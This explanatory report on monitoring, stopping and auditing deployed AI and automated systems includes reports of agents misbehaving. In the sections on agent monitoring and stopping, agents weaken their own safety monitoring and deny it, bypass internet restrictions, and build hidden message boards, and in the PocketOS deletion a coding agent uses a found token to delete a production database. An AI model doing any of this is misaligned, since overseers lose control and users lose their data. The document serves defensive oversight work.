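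Developers disagree about how to safely train models that control physical equipment. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training in a simulator, because a model that learned on live equipment could overheat it. Zhan and colleagues trained only on past data because they considered accurate simulators too hard to build. With either method, a fallback matters most in the first hours of live operation, when the model faces conditions it has not experienced.

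At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, learning agents directly control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025), which supplied the agents to the oil company Aramco, trained them in a simulator and introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would still apply. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity, and operators intervened far less often. The supplier reported these figures before the detailed evaluation was complete. Fewer interventions could mean that the process is more stable, but they also give operators less practice at running it by hand.

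Switzerland's grid operator, Swissgrid, has automated the activation of *control energy*, the reserve power that restores balance when generation and consumption diverge. This was once done manually in its control room. According to Swissgrid (2026), staff hardly used its AI tool while it only gave advice, partly because using it took so much time. Between January and May 2025, the company turned the tool into an autopilot that predicts how much control energy is needed, chooses the cheapest offers and activates them. Operators regularly review the results. Swissgrid calls the project a success but gives no figures for savings or errors. Because operators review activations afterwards, the limits on each activation matter more than they did when a person made the decision.

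Other grid projects differ in how much they leave to people. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control* (Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki, 2026) describes a system that has calculated voltage settings for the grid around Nagano, Japan, since May 2023. The older method used fixed settings designed for the most severe conditions, while the new one responds to current conditions. Fukuzawa and colleagues describe the system as help for the operators. An agent went further in a pilot in Xinchang County, eastern China. Xinhua reported that during a surge of solar power, the agent ordered hydropower units to stop and changed how five power lines operated, which ended a reverse flow of electricity.

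Such direct control appears to be unusual. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* describes the use of learned controllers in real power systems as limited. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that US utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, and that uneven or unauditable outputs limit wider use. One expert told her that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it acted. Such a utility could still prevent an overflow with a valve and a float switch, but it would struggle to find out why the model had kept filling the tank.

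## What can monitoring detect, and what does it miss?

A float switch can keep a water tank from overflowing for years while the model that controls the valve slowly gets worse. To detect this decline, the company has to monitor the model, and it can track four things.

| What to watch | Example at the food distributor | When a problem shows | What can slip past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The share of sales that go to restaurants | Before the model acts | A change in what restaurants want |
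| Outputs | Order sizes and hourly spending | At once | A normal-looking quantity in the wrong unit |
| The sequence of actions | Repeated attempts to place a blocked order | Within minutes | Harm that resembles ordinary work |
| Real outcomes | Spoiled food and empty shelves | After days or months | What a different decision would have led to |

Inputs are the easiest to monitor, and many companies monitor little else. Outcomes are closest to what the distributor cares about but are the hardest to obtain. The sequence of actions matters mainly for agents. For example, if an agent tries to place a blocked order 40 times in an hour, something is clearly wrong, but spending looks normal because every attempt failed.

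### Measuring a change in the inputs

Suppose the distributor's forecasting model learned from a year in which restaurants and shops each placed half of all customer orders. This month, restaurants placed 70%. Engineers call such a change in the data *drift*. Industry's usual measure of it is the *population stability index* (PSI), which compares each category's share with its share in a reference period:

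PSI = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For the two types of customer,

PSI = (0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

The PSI is zero when the shares are identical, and it has no upper limit. Whether 0.17 is large depends on which rule of thumb the distributor uses. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) discusses a scale on which a PSI between 0.10 and 0.25 is a moderate change and anything higher requires action. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper boundary at 0.2. A PSI of 0.22 would therefore be moderate on the first scale but significant on the second.

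Ba objects that the usual boundaries have no statistical basis, because they ignore the size of the samples. A test developed by Yurdakul and Naranjo takes it into account by calculating

PSI × (n × m) / (n + m)

where n and m are the numbers of observations in the two samples. With two categories and reasonably large samples, the result exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time if nothing has changed. For two samples of 20 orders, a PSI of 0.17 gives 1.7, so the shift could easily be chance. For two samples of 400, it gives 34, which chance would almost never produce. Like the calculation for the 3,000 clean orders, however, the test assumes that orders are independent, which is doubtful when they share one day's weather and promotions.

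Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 10,000 orders in each sample, a shift from 50% to 51.4% is statistically significant, although the PSI is below 0.001 and the change is too small to matter to a manager. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a paper on credit scoring, reports Du Pisanie and Visagie's argument that exact stability is too strict a standard. They prefer to ask whether a change is large enough to harm the predictions.

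*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) also warns that a small category can dominate the index and set off false alarms. If hotels' share of orders fell from 8% to 0.5%, that category alone would add 0.21 to the index, more than the whole shift from shops to restaurants. If hotels stopped ordering, the index would be undefined because its formula would require the logarithm of zero. Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, when there are small categories.

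False alarms also increase with the number of variables tested. A distributor that tests 40 unchanged variables every day at the 5% level will get two false alarms a day on average. Statistical corrections can reduce this number, but they make it harder to detect a real change in any one variable.

### Drift without error, and error without drift

A PSI of 0.17 doesn't show whether the forecasts have become worse. If the model gets 3% of forecasts badly wrong for restaurants and shops alike, the shift towards restaurants leaves the overall error rate at 3%. If the rate is 5% for restaurants and 1% for shops, the shift raises it from 3% to 3.8%. If restaurants are easier to predict than shops, the error rate falls.

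*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) judges a drift alarm partly by how well it separates periods of stable performance from unstable ones. The researchers had to choose the alarm's threshold in advance, because data from a stable reference period contain no examples of drift. To check the threshold afterwards, they used the state of emergency that Massachusetts declared on 10 March 2020 as the approximate start of a real change, but few deployers have such a clear date to test against.

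Errors can also appear while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a supplier starts selling olive oil by the case under the old item code. The stock counts, the sales and the agent's orders for 50 look the same as last month, but each delivery now contains 600 bottles. The right response to the same inputs has changed, which engineers call *concept drift*. Neither an input monitor nor an output monitor can detect it in this case, so the first sign is that the warehouse gets crowded.

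A deployer who checks one variable at a time can miss a change in how the inputs relate to each other. Suppose half of the orders come from restaurants and half from shops, and half are for fresh food and half for dry goods. If restaurants start buying only fresh food and shops only dry goods, those shares can stay the same, and each variable's population stability index (PSI) would then be zero.

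### Outcomes that arrive late or never

If it takes three weeks to learn whether an order sold or spoiled, the agent places another 8,400 orders before the distributor can judge the first one. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

Monitoring can't observe the outcomes of some decisions. Suppose a lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of them (5%) fail to repay. The other 400 never get a loan, so nobody learns whether they would have repaid it. If 20 of them (also 5%) would have defaulted, the model did no better than choosing at random. If 160 (40%) would have defaulted, the model did its job well, but the lender's records would look the same in both cases.

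The lender could find out by approving a few rejected applicants at random. If it lent to 40 of them and eight defaulted, the true default rate among all the rejected applicants would probably be between 9% and 36%, which would rule out both of those possibilities. The lender would lose money on some of these loans. A hospital can't withhold treatment from patients at random for the same purpose, so some models will always have gaps in their record.

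When outcomes take a long time to appear, earlier signals can help. A missed first payment is an early sign of a bad loan, and customer complaints may arrive before the month's waste figures. OpenAI uses AI models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then has the models check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. The company uses mood to choose which conversations to inspect, not as a goal. This is sensible because a model trained to keep users cheerful could learn to flatter them.

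A model's decisions can also change the data that the deployer uses to judge it. If the agent orders too much salmon, the distributor may cut the price to sell it all. Sales then rise to match the order, so the forecast looks accurate. A monitor that compares forecasts with sales would miss the mistake, but one that tracks profit per fish would catch it.

### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals provide a well-documented example of these problems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

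In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on data from 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes. The researchers measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sepsis case a higher score than a randomly chosen case without sepsis. The model had an AUC of 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

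At the researchers' alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of them. About one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. Doctors had already noticed many of the flagged patients with sepsis, and only 183 of those flagged had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged stays for each patient whose treatment might have improved. Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms but caused the model to miss even more cases.

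Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins. He considered Epic's definition, based on billing codes, imprecise and not clinically meaningful. When a model is monitored, whoever defines the outcome has a large influence on its score.

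*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later tests of the first version at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that this version learns from each hospital's own data, while the first used the same fixed weights everywhere.

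The new version of the sepsis model is better than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

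The new version still produces many false alarms. Staff have to deal with four to eight alerts for each correct one if an alert counts as correct whenever sepsis develops later in the stay, and 21 to 35 if sepsis has to develop within 12 hours. The second figure is more relevant to a nurse deciding what to do tonight. The threshold that caught 60% of cases varied from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a setting copied from another hospital could work badly.

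The 60% figure leaves out some patients. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed reduces the share caught from 60% to about 42%.

The study's outcome data also depended on treatment, because a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if staff had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated therefore counted as not having it. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues consider a large distortion less likely, because sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch and the hospitals had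 already used alerts from the first version.

Accuracy figures can also be distorted in the opposite direction, making a model look worse because its alerts helped patients. Suppose 20 of 100 flagged patients would have developed sepsis, but early treatment prevents it in five of them. Only 15 alerts then appear correct. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives, and accuracy figures alone can't show whether it did.

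### Why most alerts are false

Monitoring agents presents the same difficulty as monitoring for sepsis, but the harm is usually much rarer. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and five are harmful. Suppose also that a monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

true alerts = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false alerts = 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The share of alerts that are correct, called *precision*, is 4.5 / 104.5, or about 4%. Someone who checks these alerts will find a harmful action in about one of every 23. Detecting every harmful action would raise precision only to 4.8%. For half of the alerts to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag at most 0.045% of harmless actions, or about one in 2,200.

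Low precision can be tolerable if there are few alerts. The distributor's agent takes 25 days to place 10,000 orders, so a buyer would get about four alerts a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take her 42 minutes a day. A company whose agents take 10,000 actions an hour would need at least 18 people on duty to spend the same time on each alert.

A second check can remove many of the false alerts. If it kept 90% of the true alerts and discarded 95% of the false ones, about four true and five false alerts would remain. The two checks together would detect 81% of harmful actions, compared with 90% for the first check alone. Wong and colleagues simulated a simpler but less effective method, silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one. This greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

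A deployer also needs to know how much harm the monitor misses, and random sampling is a poor way to measure this when harm is rare. In the example, the monitor misses an average of one harmful action for every 20,000 actions the system takes. Checking 300 unflagged actions at random would have about a 1.5% chance of finding a harmful one. Even if the monitor detected no harm at all, the chance would be only about 14%, so finding nothing is weak evidence that the monitor works. Planting known harmful actions in a test system gives a much better estimate, at least for the kinds of harm the testers think of.

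### Watching agents at work

OpenAI has described a monitor for long-running sessions that examines an agent's whole sequence of actions rather than one action at a time. When the monitor detects something suspicious, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity.

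The test is useful evidence that the monitor can detect failures OpenAI already knew about, but weaker evidence that it can detect new kinds. Replaying sessions that went wrong also tells us little about false alarms in the far larger number of sessions that go right. Pausing is reasonable for most programming work, which can usually wait, but false alarms would do the distributor more harm if they delayed bread.

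*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR, the research organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, began the list for a report covering February to March 2026 and has added to it since. In 25 of the cases, the agent exceeded its task and tried to hide something. In five, its deception could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it.

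This conclusion needs some caution because of how METR found the cases. An agent that hid its actions successfully would probably not be on the list. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests of agents' abilities, and METR chose the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models, three come from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Anthropic's large share partly reflects how much it publishes, so the share doesn't show that Anthropic's models misbehave more often. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

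Companies also choose what to disclose. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and publishing cases of misalignment, along with six reports from the previous six months. The following month, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A deployer should therefore keep the monitor and the logs it reads where the agent cannot change them.

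### Who answers an alert, and how quickly?

Developers often have a second model read agents' transcripts after the work is finished, and pass suspicious ones to people. This can reveal a pattern across many sessions, but it can't prevent the first harmful action. How much damage follows depends on two delays:

damage = loss per hour × (time to detect + time to respond)

At its normal pace, the distributor's agent spends $250,000 an hour. Suppose a faulty price list makes every order wrong. If the monitor adds up spending once an hour and the buyer responds to the alert 40 minutes later, the agent can place 83 bad orders worth $415,000. If the monitor checks every five minutes and she responds in ten, it can place about 12, worth $60,000. A better detection rate would make no difference here, since the monitor detects the problem in both cases.

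The half-hour hold on outgoing orders is useful only if someone reads the alert within that half-hour. The distributor needs a named person on duty whenever the agent is running, including during the 3 a.m. restocking, and a second person in case the first doesn't answer. Whoever responds needs the authority to pause the agent without asking a manager. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the program can pause the affected orders itself.

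The person on duty also needs to know which alert to read first. As with approvals, alerts about costly and irreversible orders should come first, especially when the half-hour hold is about to end. Each alert should include the order, the reason for the flag and the agent's recent actions, or she will spend most of her ten minutes looking for them.

A week without alerts may mean that the agent has behaved well, that the monitor has stopped working, or that the monitor was never connected, as in the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The distributor can tell these apart by sending a false order through a test supplier account at an unannounced time each day and measuring how long someone takes to respond.

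## How is a bad decision stopped and undone?

An alert alone doesn't stop an agent. *OpenAI pauses work on top AI models after agent slips past* (Arntz, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had bypassed internet restrictions and kept running after an alert. The damage depends on how soon a person or system stops the agent and how much it can do before then.

Suppose a software update makes every item in the distributor's warehouse look out of stock, and the agent reorders all of them. At its normal pace of 50 orders an hour and $5,000 an order, six hours of wrong orders come to

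50 × $5,000 × 6 = $1.5 million

A cap of $100,000 an hour would block every order after the twentieth. If the distributor also detects the failure and stops the agent within an hour, the wrong orders total at most $100,000.

| | Stopped after six hours | Stopped after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| No hourly cap | $1.5 million | $250,000 |
| Cap of $100,000 an hour | $600,000 | $100,000 |

These figures are the value of the orders placed. The final loss depends on how many the distributor can cancel, return or sell.

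During the day, the cap would also hold back 30 of every 50 correct orders, because correct orders come to $250,000 an hour. The distributor could use this cap at night, when fewer people are watching, and set a daytime cap of $300,000 an hour. The higher cap would not stop wrong orders that arrive at the normal pace, but it would limit a stuck program that could otherwise send the day's 400 orders, worth $2 million, in minutes.

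How the software counts an hour also matters. If the cap resets on the hour and the failure starts at 10:30, the agent can spend $100,000 before 11:00 and another $100,000 before 11:30. A cap on spending in the previous 60 minutes prevents this.

### From slowing an agent to shutting it down

An hourly cap is a kind of *rate limit*, a ceiling on the number or value of actions in a given period. Like the ceiling on single orders, it works whatever the cause of the failure. But it only slows the agent, which can still place 20 wrong orders every hour.

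A *circuit breaker* is software that stops the agent when a measurement crosses a threshold, and keeps it stopped until someone resets the breaker. The distributor's breaker could trip when the pre-execution check escalates ten orders within 15 minutes. If the threshold is too low, the rush before a holiday will trip it, and staff who have to reset the breaker every week will be tempted to switch it off. After a reset, the breaker can let a few orders through and wait for a buyer to confirm them before allowing the rest.

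The person on duty can also revoke the agent's credential, so that the purchasing system rejects its next request even if an attacker controls the program. This needs testing in advance, because some systems check a credential only when a session begins, so an open session can continue after the credential is revoked. Revocation also fails if the agent can find another credential.

A full shutdown stops the agent's entire program, including any part that reads files, sends emails or starts other agents. It is the safest choice when nobody knows which of the agent's permissions is causing the harm. But it may destroy evidence, because the program loses whatever it held in memory.

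### Orders already in the queue

Revoking the token prevents new orders, but the purchasing system holds the orders it has already accepted for half an hour and then sends them to suppliers under its own credentials, so the buyer also has to freeze the outgoing queue. Suppose the first wrong order came at 10:00 and the $100,000 cap blocked the agent after the twentieth, just before 10:23. If the buyer freezes the queue at 10:40, 11 orders are still on hold, and she can delete them at no cost. The other nine, worth $45,000, have already gone to suppliers.

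Paused work can also cause trouble when it resumes. Orders that wait over a weekend rely on Friday's stock count, and the fallback rule may have ordered the same bread in the meantime. The program should rerun the pre-execution check on each order with current data before releasing it. Someone also has to suspend scheduled jobs, or the 3 a.m. restocking job may start a new copy of the agent with a new token.

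Stopping an agent can do harm if it interrupts a task halfway. For example, if the agent switches suppliers by cancelling one order and then placing another, a shutdown between the two steps leaves the distributor with no order. The program should record which steps it has finished, so that a person or the fallback can complete the task or reverse it. Physical equipment also needs a fallback controller, because a pump or a moving car may not be safe if its software stops.

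### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

One of the best-documented cases of a company failing to stop its own software involved no AI. On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out the causes, though Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

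Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. An old function in the router, unused since 2003, had relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old function. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on the old function. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.

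The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight had warnings and a limit, but no automatic control connected them to the router. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails identifying the error, but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, Knight built up $2 million of unwanted positions in about a second. Knight's monitoring screen didn't show the limit, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the account growing but couldn't quickly work out why.

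Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting the router, so its technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which started the old function on those servers too. If they had disconnected the router first, this mistake would not have placed any more trades.

Knight's router was conventional software that did what its code specified. The exchanges received valid orders from an authorised sender faster than people could follow, and no control compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. An AI agent with a purchasing token can fail in the same way, and it may also look for another route when something blocks it, which the router could not do. The limits and the off switch therefore have to be in a system that the agent can't change.

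### Limits before the order leaves

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 to prevent this kind of failure. It requires brokers and dealers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block certain orders before they reach the market. The distributor could adopt the same controls voluntarily.

| Orders the rule requires a broker to block | Equivalent at the distributor |
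|---|---|
| Those that exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, in total, for a customer or the firm | The daily spending limit, including unconfirmed orders |
| Those with a price or size outside appropriate limits, singly or over a short period | The limits on single orders and hourly spending |
| Those that appear to be duplicates | A comparison with open orders |

The SEC found that Knight's monitoring screen couldn't satisfy the rule, because it showed positions only after the trades had happened. Knight's controls against erroneous orders acted before orders reached the router, so they couldn't catch an error that began inside it. At the distributor, a check on the agent's request would similarly miss a fault in the tool that translates the request for the purchasing system. A final limit in the purchasing system would catch the faulty order if it were large enough.

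Knight had also missed an earlier chance to find the weakness. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to generate prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

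### Stopping by default

Knight's staff kept the router running while they tried to find out what was wrong. The distributor's program could instead pause orders whenever an alert goes unanswered for ten minutes.

The right deadline depends on how fast the harm grows. In ten minutes, the distributor's agent places about eight orders worth $40,000, all of which would still be in the outgoing hold. If Knight's loss had built up evenly, a ten-minute wait would have allowed roughly $100 million of it.

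Such a default doesn't help if responders don't recognise how serious the problem is. According to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May 2026. But the leaders handling a failure of its internal package service on 5 July did not realise that the agents had built a message board there or how important it was. They rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and revoked the agents' credentials. On 8 July the agents regained internet access by another route and set up a new message board. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed within days, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. The company says it is now using much more computing power to monitor its models' written reasoning so it can intervene sooner.

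### Withdrawing part of a system's authority

A deployer or regulator that knows where a system fails can withdraw the system's authority there and leave the rest in place. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a restriction to Waymo's permit that barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

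ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo paused commercial freeway rides the same day in every market where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept offering rides on city streets and testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. According to Waymo, the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

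A full shutdown would also have ended city rides, although these incidents had happened on freeways. A ban covering only construction zones would have relied on the cars to avoid areas they had repeatedly failed to avoid. A freeway ban is much easier to enforce because Waymo can keep freeways off the cars' routes.

Deciding when to give the authority back is harder. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that Waymo had already paused freeway driving in May after similar incidents, and that its cars were returning to freeways by late July. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports the DMV's finding that the problem had persisted despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps. The ban now stays until Waymo shows that its corrections work. The distributor could set a similar condition by replaying the failed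 morning's data through the repaired agent before issuing a new token.

### Restoring data and compensating for actions

*Restoring* a system means replacing its current state with a saved copy. *Compensating* for an action means taking a new action that counteracts it, such as cancelling an order, refunding a payment or returning goods. The distributor can restore its own data, but it can only compensate for an order that has already reached a supplier.

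Undoing a decision the wrong way can add to the damage. Suppose the distributor responds to the nine wrong orders that went out by restoring last night's copy of its purchasing database. The orders disappear from its records, but the suppliers still have them and will still deliver the goods. The morning's correct orders disappear too, so the agent finds no record of them and may order the same goods again. The distributor would do better to keep the records, ask for nine cancellations and mark each order as cancelled only when the supplier confirms it.

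If six suppliers cancel for free, two charge a 20% fee and one has already delivered fresh fish that nobody will buy, the nine orders cost

2 × $1,000 + $5,000 = $7,000

Cancellations and refunds need request numbers too, for the same reason as orders.

Some actions can't be undone by either method. If the agent emails customers' records to a stranger, the distributor can delete its own copy of the message but not the stranger's. A leaked password does less lasting harm, because the distributor can replace it. Knight could only close its unwanted positions at whatever price the market offered. A deletion is permanent if there is no other copy.

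A delay before such an action takes effect leaves time to reverse it, as the half-hour hold does for orders. Where a delay isn't possible, the action needs stricter limits or approval beforehand.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It searched for another, found a token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The deletion took a single request and nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that the token could also delete a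 database.

Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both sides agree that the token had far more access than its purpose required. Crane wrote that Railway didn't offer narrower tokens, while Abdelwahab wrote that it did but had not made the choice obvious. Railway's website already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the programming interface the agent used carried them out immediately.

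The accounts also differ on the backups, mainly because Crane wrote before Railway had recovered the data. He reported that the backups were in the same volume as the database and had disappeared with it. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday, as people arrived to collect cars, Crane helped his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no accounts in the restored database but were still being billed.

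Railway, however, also kept disaster backups at another site. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, but Railway recovered PocketOS's database in full. PocketOS still suffered days of disruption.

Keeping a backup at another site protects it from a fire, but not from a token that can delete files at both sites. So the backup system needs its own credentials, which neither the agent nor the live database holds. The distributor could let its live system add new copies but not change or delete old ones, and require a separate administrator's login to remove them. It should also practise restoring from its backups, because PocketOS didn't find out which of its copies were usable until it needed them.

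Railway now delays deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours too. The delay protects a whole volume, but not the data inside a working database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer, docrocket-mad, asked for help after a command erased a company's bookings and financial records. Someone replied in the support thread that the volume was intact, so Railway couldn't reverse a command run inside the database unless the customer had made backups.

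### Can an agent repair its own mistakes?

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tests a system that makes an agent respond to incidents it has caused. Each of the system's rules names a tool, describes a harmful result and gives a remedy. For example, if running code has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, the agent should delete the copy and check for others. After each use of the tool, the agent compares the current state with the description. If they match, it carries out the remedy and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

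The researchers gave risky tasks to three kinds of agent, all based on GPT-5. The table adds up the results for all three, counting only tasks in which the agent caused an incident.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Recurrence prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 | All 122 that were considered repairable | 535 |
| Handles objects in a simulated home | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
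| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

The perfect repair score for code covers only 7 of the 25 types of incident. Xiao and colleagues treated the other 18, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online, as irreversible. These accounted for 445 of the 567 incidents. Some of the 18 were faults in code the agent had written, which a programmer could still correct, so the share of permanent harm is smaller. Even so, the system could not have undone a deletion like the one at PocketOS without a separate backup.

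The detection rates probably overstate how well the system would handle unfamiliar failures. Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same hazards they tested, and judged the outcomes by hand. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, the agents detected 85% to 96% of incidents, but some of those rules specified impossible remedies, such as restoring a file that no longer existed. The 85 safe tasks produced no false alarms, but the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35, so it had fewer chances to raise one.

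Speed is another limit. The coding agent took an average of 6.9 seconds to recognise an incident and 10.5 seconds to respond, which in total is longer than the PocketOS deletion took. The checks also made safe tasks in the simulated home and the browser take 40% to 44% longer.

An agent that misunderstood the original task may also misunderstand the repair. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes an engineer's warning that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse with further actions based on it. The distributor could give the repair to a separate program that is allowed to cancel orders but not place them. If that program made a mistake, it might cancel a good order and leave a shelf empty, but it couldn't buy another 600 bottles of olive oil.

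## What must be recorded so that a decision can be audited?

Cancelling an order limits the loss but doesn't explain the mistake. Suppose the distributor's finance department asks in October who agreed to an unusually large olive oil order in May. The buyer has forgotten, the agent has no memory of the order, and the developer has since replaced the model. An auditor has to work from whatever the distributor recorded at the time.

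### Five conditions

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues derive five conditions by asking what evidence an auditor needs for each part of a verdict.

| Condition | Auditor's question | A failure at the distributor |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | The log contains the order but not the quantity |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what context? | The log omits two blocked attempts before the order went through |
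| Rules checkable from the record | Did the action comply? | The log lacks the sales figure that a quantity limit depends on |
| Traceable responsibility | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent but not the person or schedule that started it |
| Trustworthy evidence | Could someone have changed the record? | Staff can edit the log without leaving a trace |

A log could list all 400 of the day's orders but omit the quantities, leaving the auditor unable to reconstruct any of them. The log should also record blocked attempts, because the same final order could be a routine purchase or the agent's third try at getting around a spending limit. To show who was responsible, it should include the whole chain of people and agents that Tallam proposes attaching to each request.

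Nian and colleagues argue that an audit needs all five conditions, but they do not formally prove that the list is complete, and they leave each deployer to decide how much evidence is enough. They also consider only rules that software can check, such as "a senior buyer must approve any order above four weeks' sales". Whether an order was sensible is still a matter of judgement, however good the record is.

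### The record of one purchase order

A usable record of the olive oil order might look like this. A shared request number links the entries.

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Input versions | Stock file of 12 May, 09:00 (40 bottles); average sales of 50 bottles a week; price list 31 ($25 a bottle) | Warehouse and purchasing systems |
| Model version | The exact release and its settings | Agent's program |
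| Instructions | Standing instructions, version 12; task "restock oils", started by the 9 a.m. schedule | Agent's program |
| Proposed action | Order 240 bottles for $6,000 | Pre-execution check |
| Rule result | Purchasing rules, version 7: escalated, because 240 exceeds four weeks' sales (200) | Pre-execution check |
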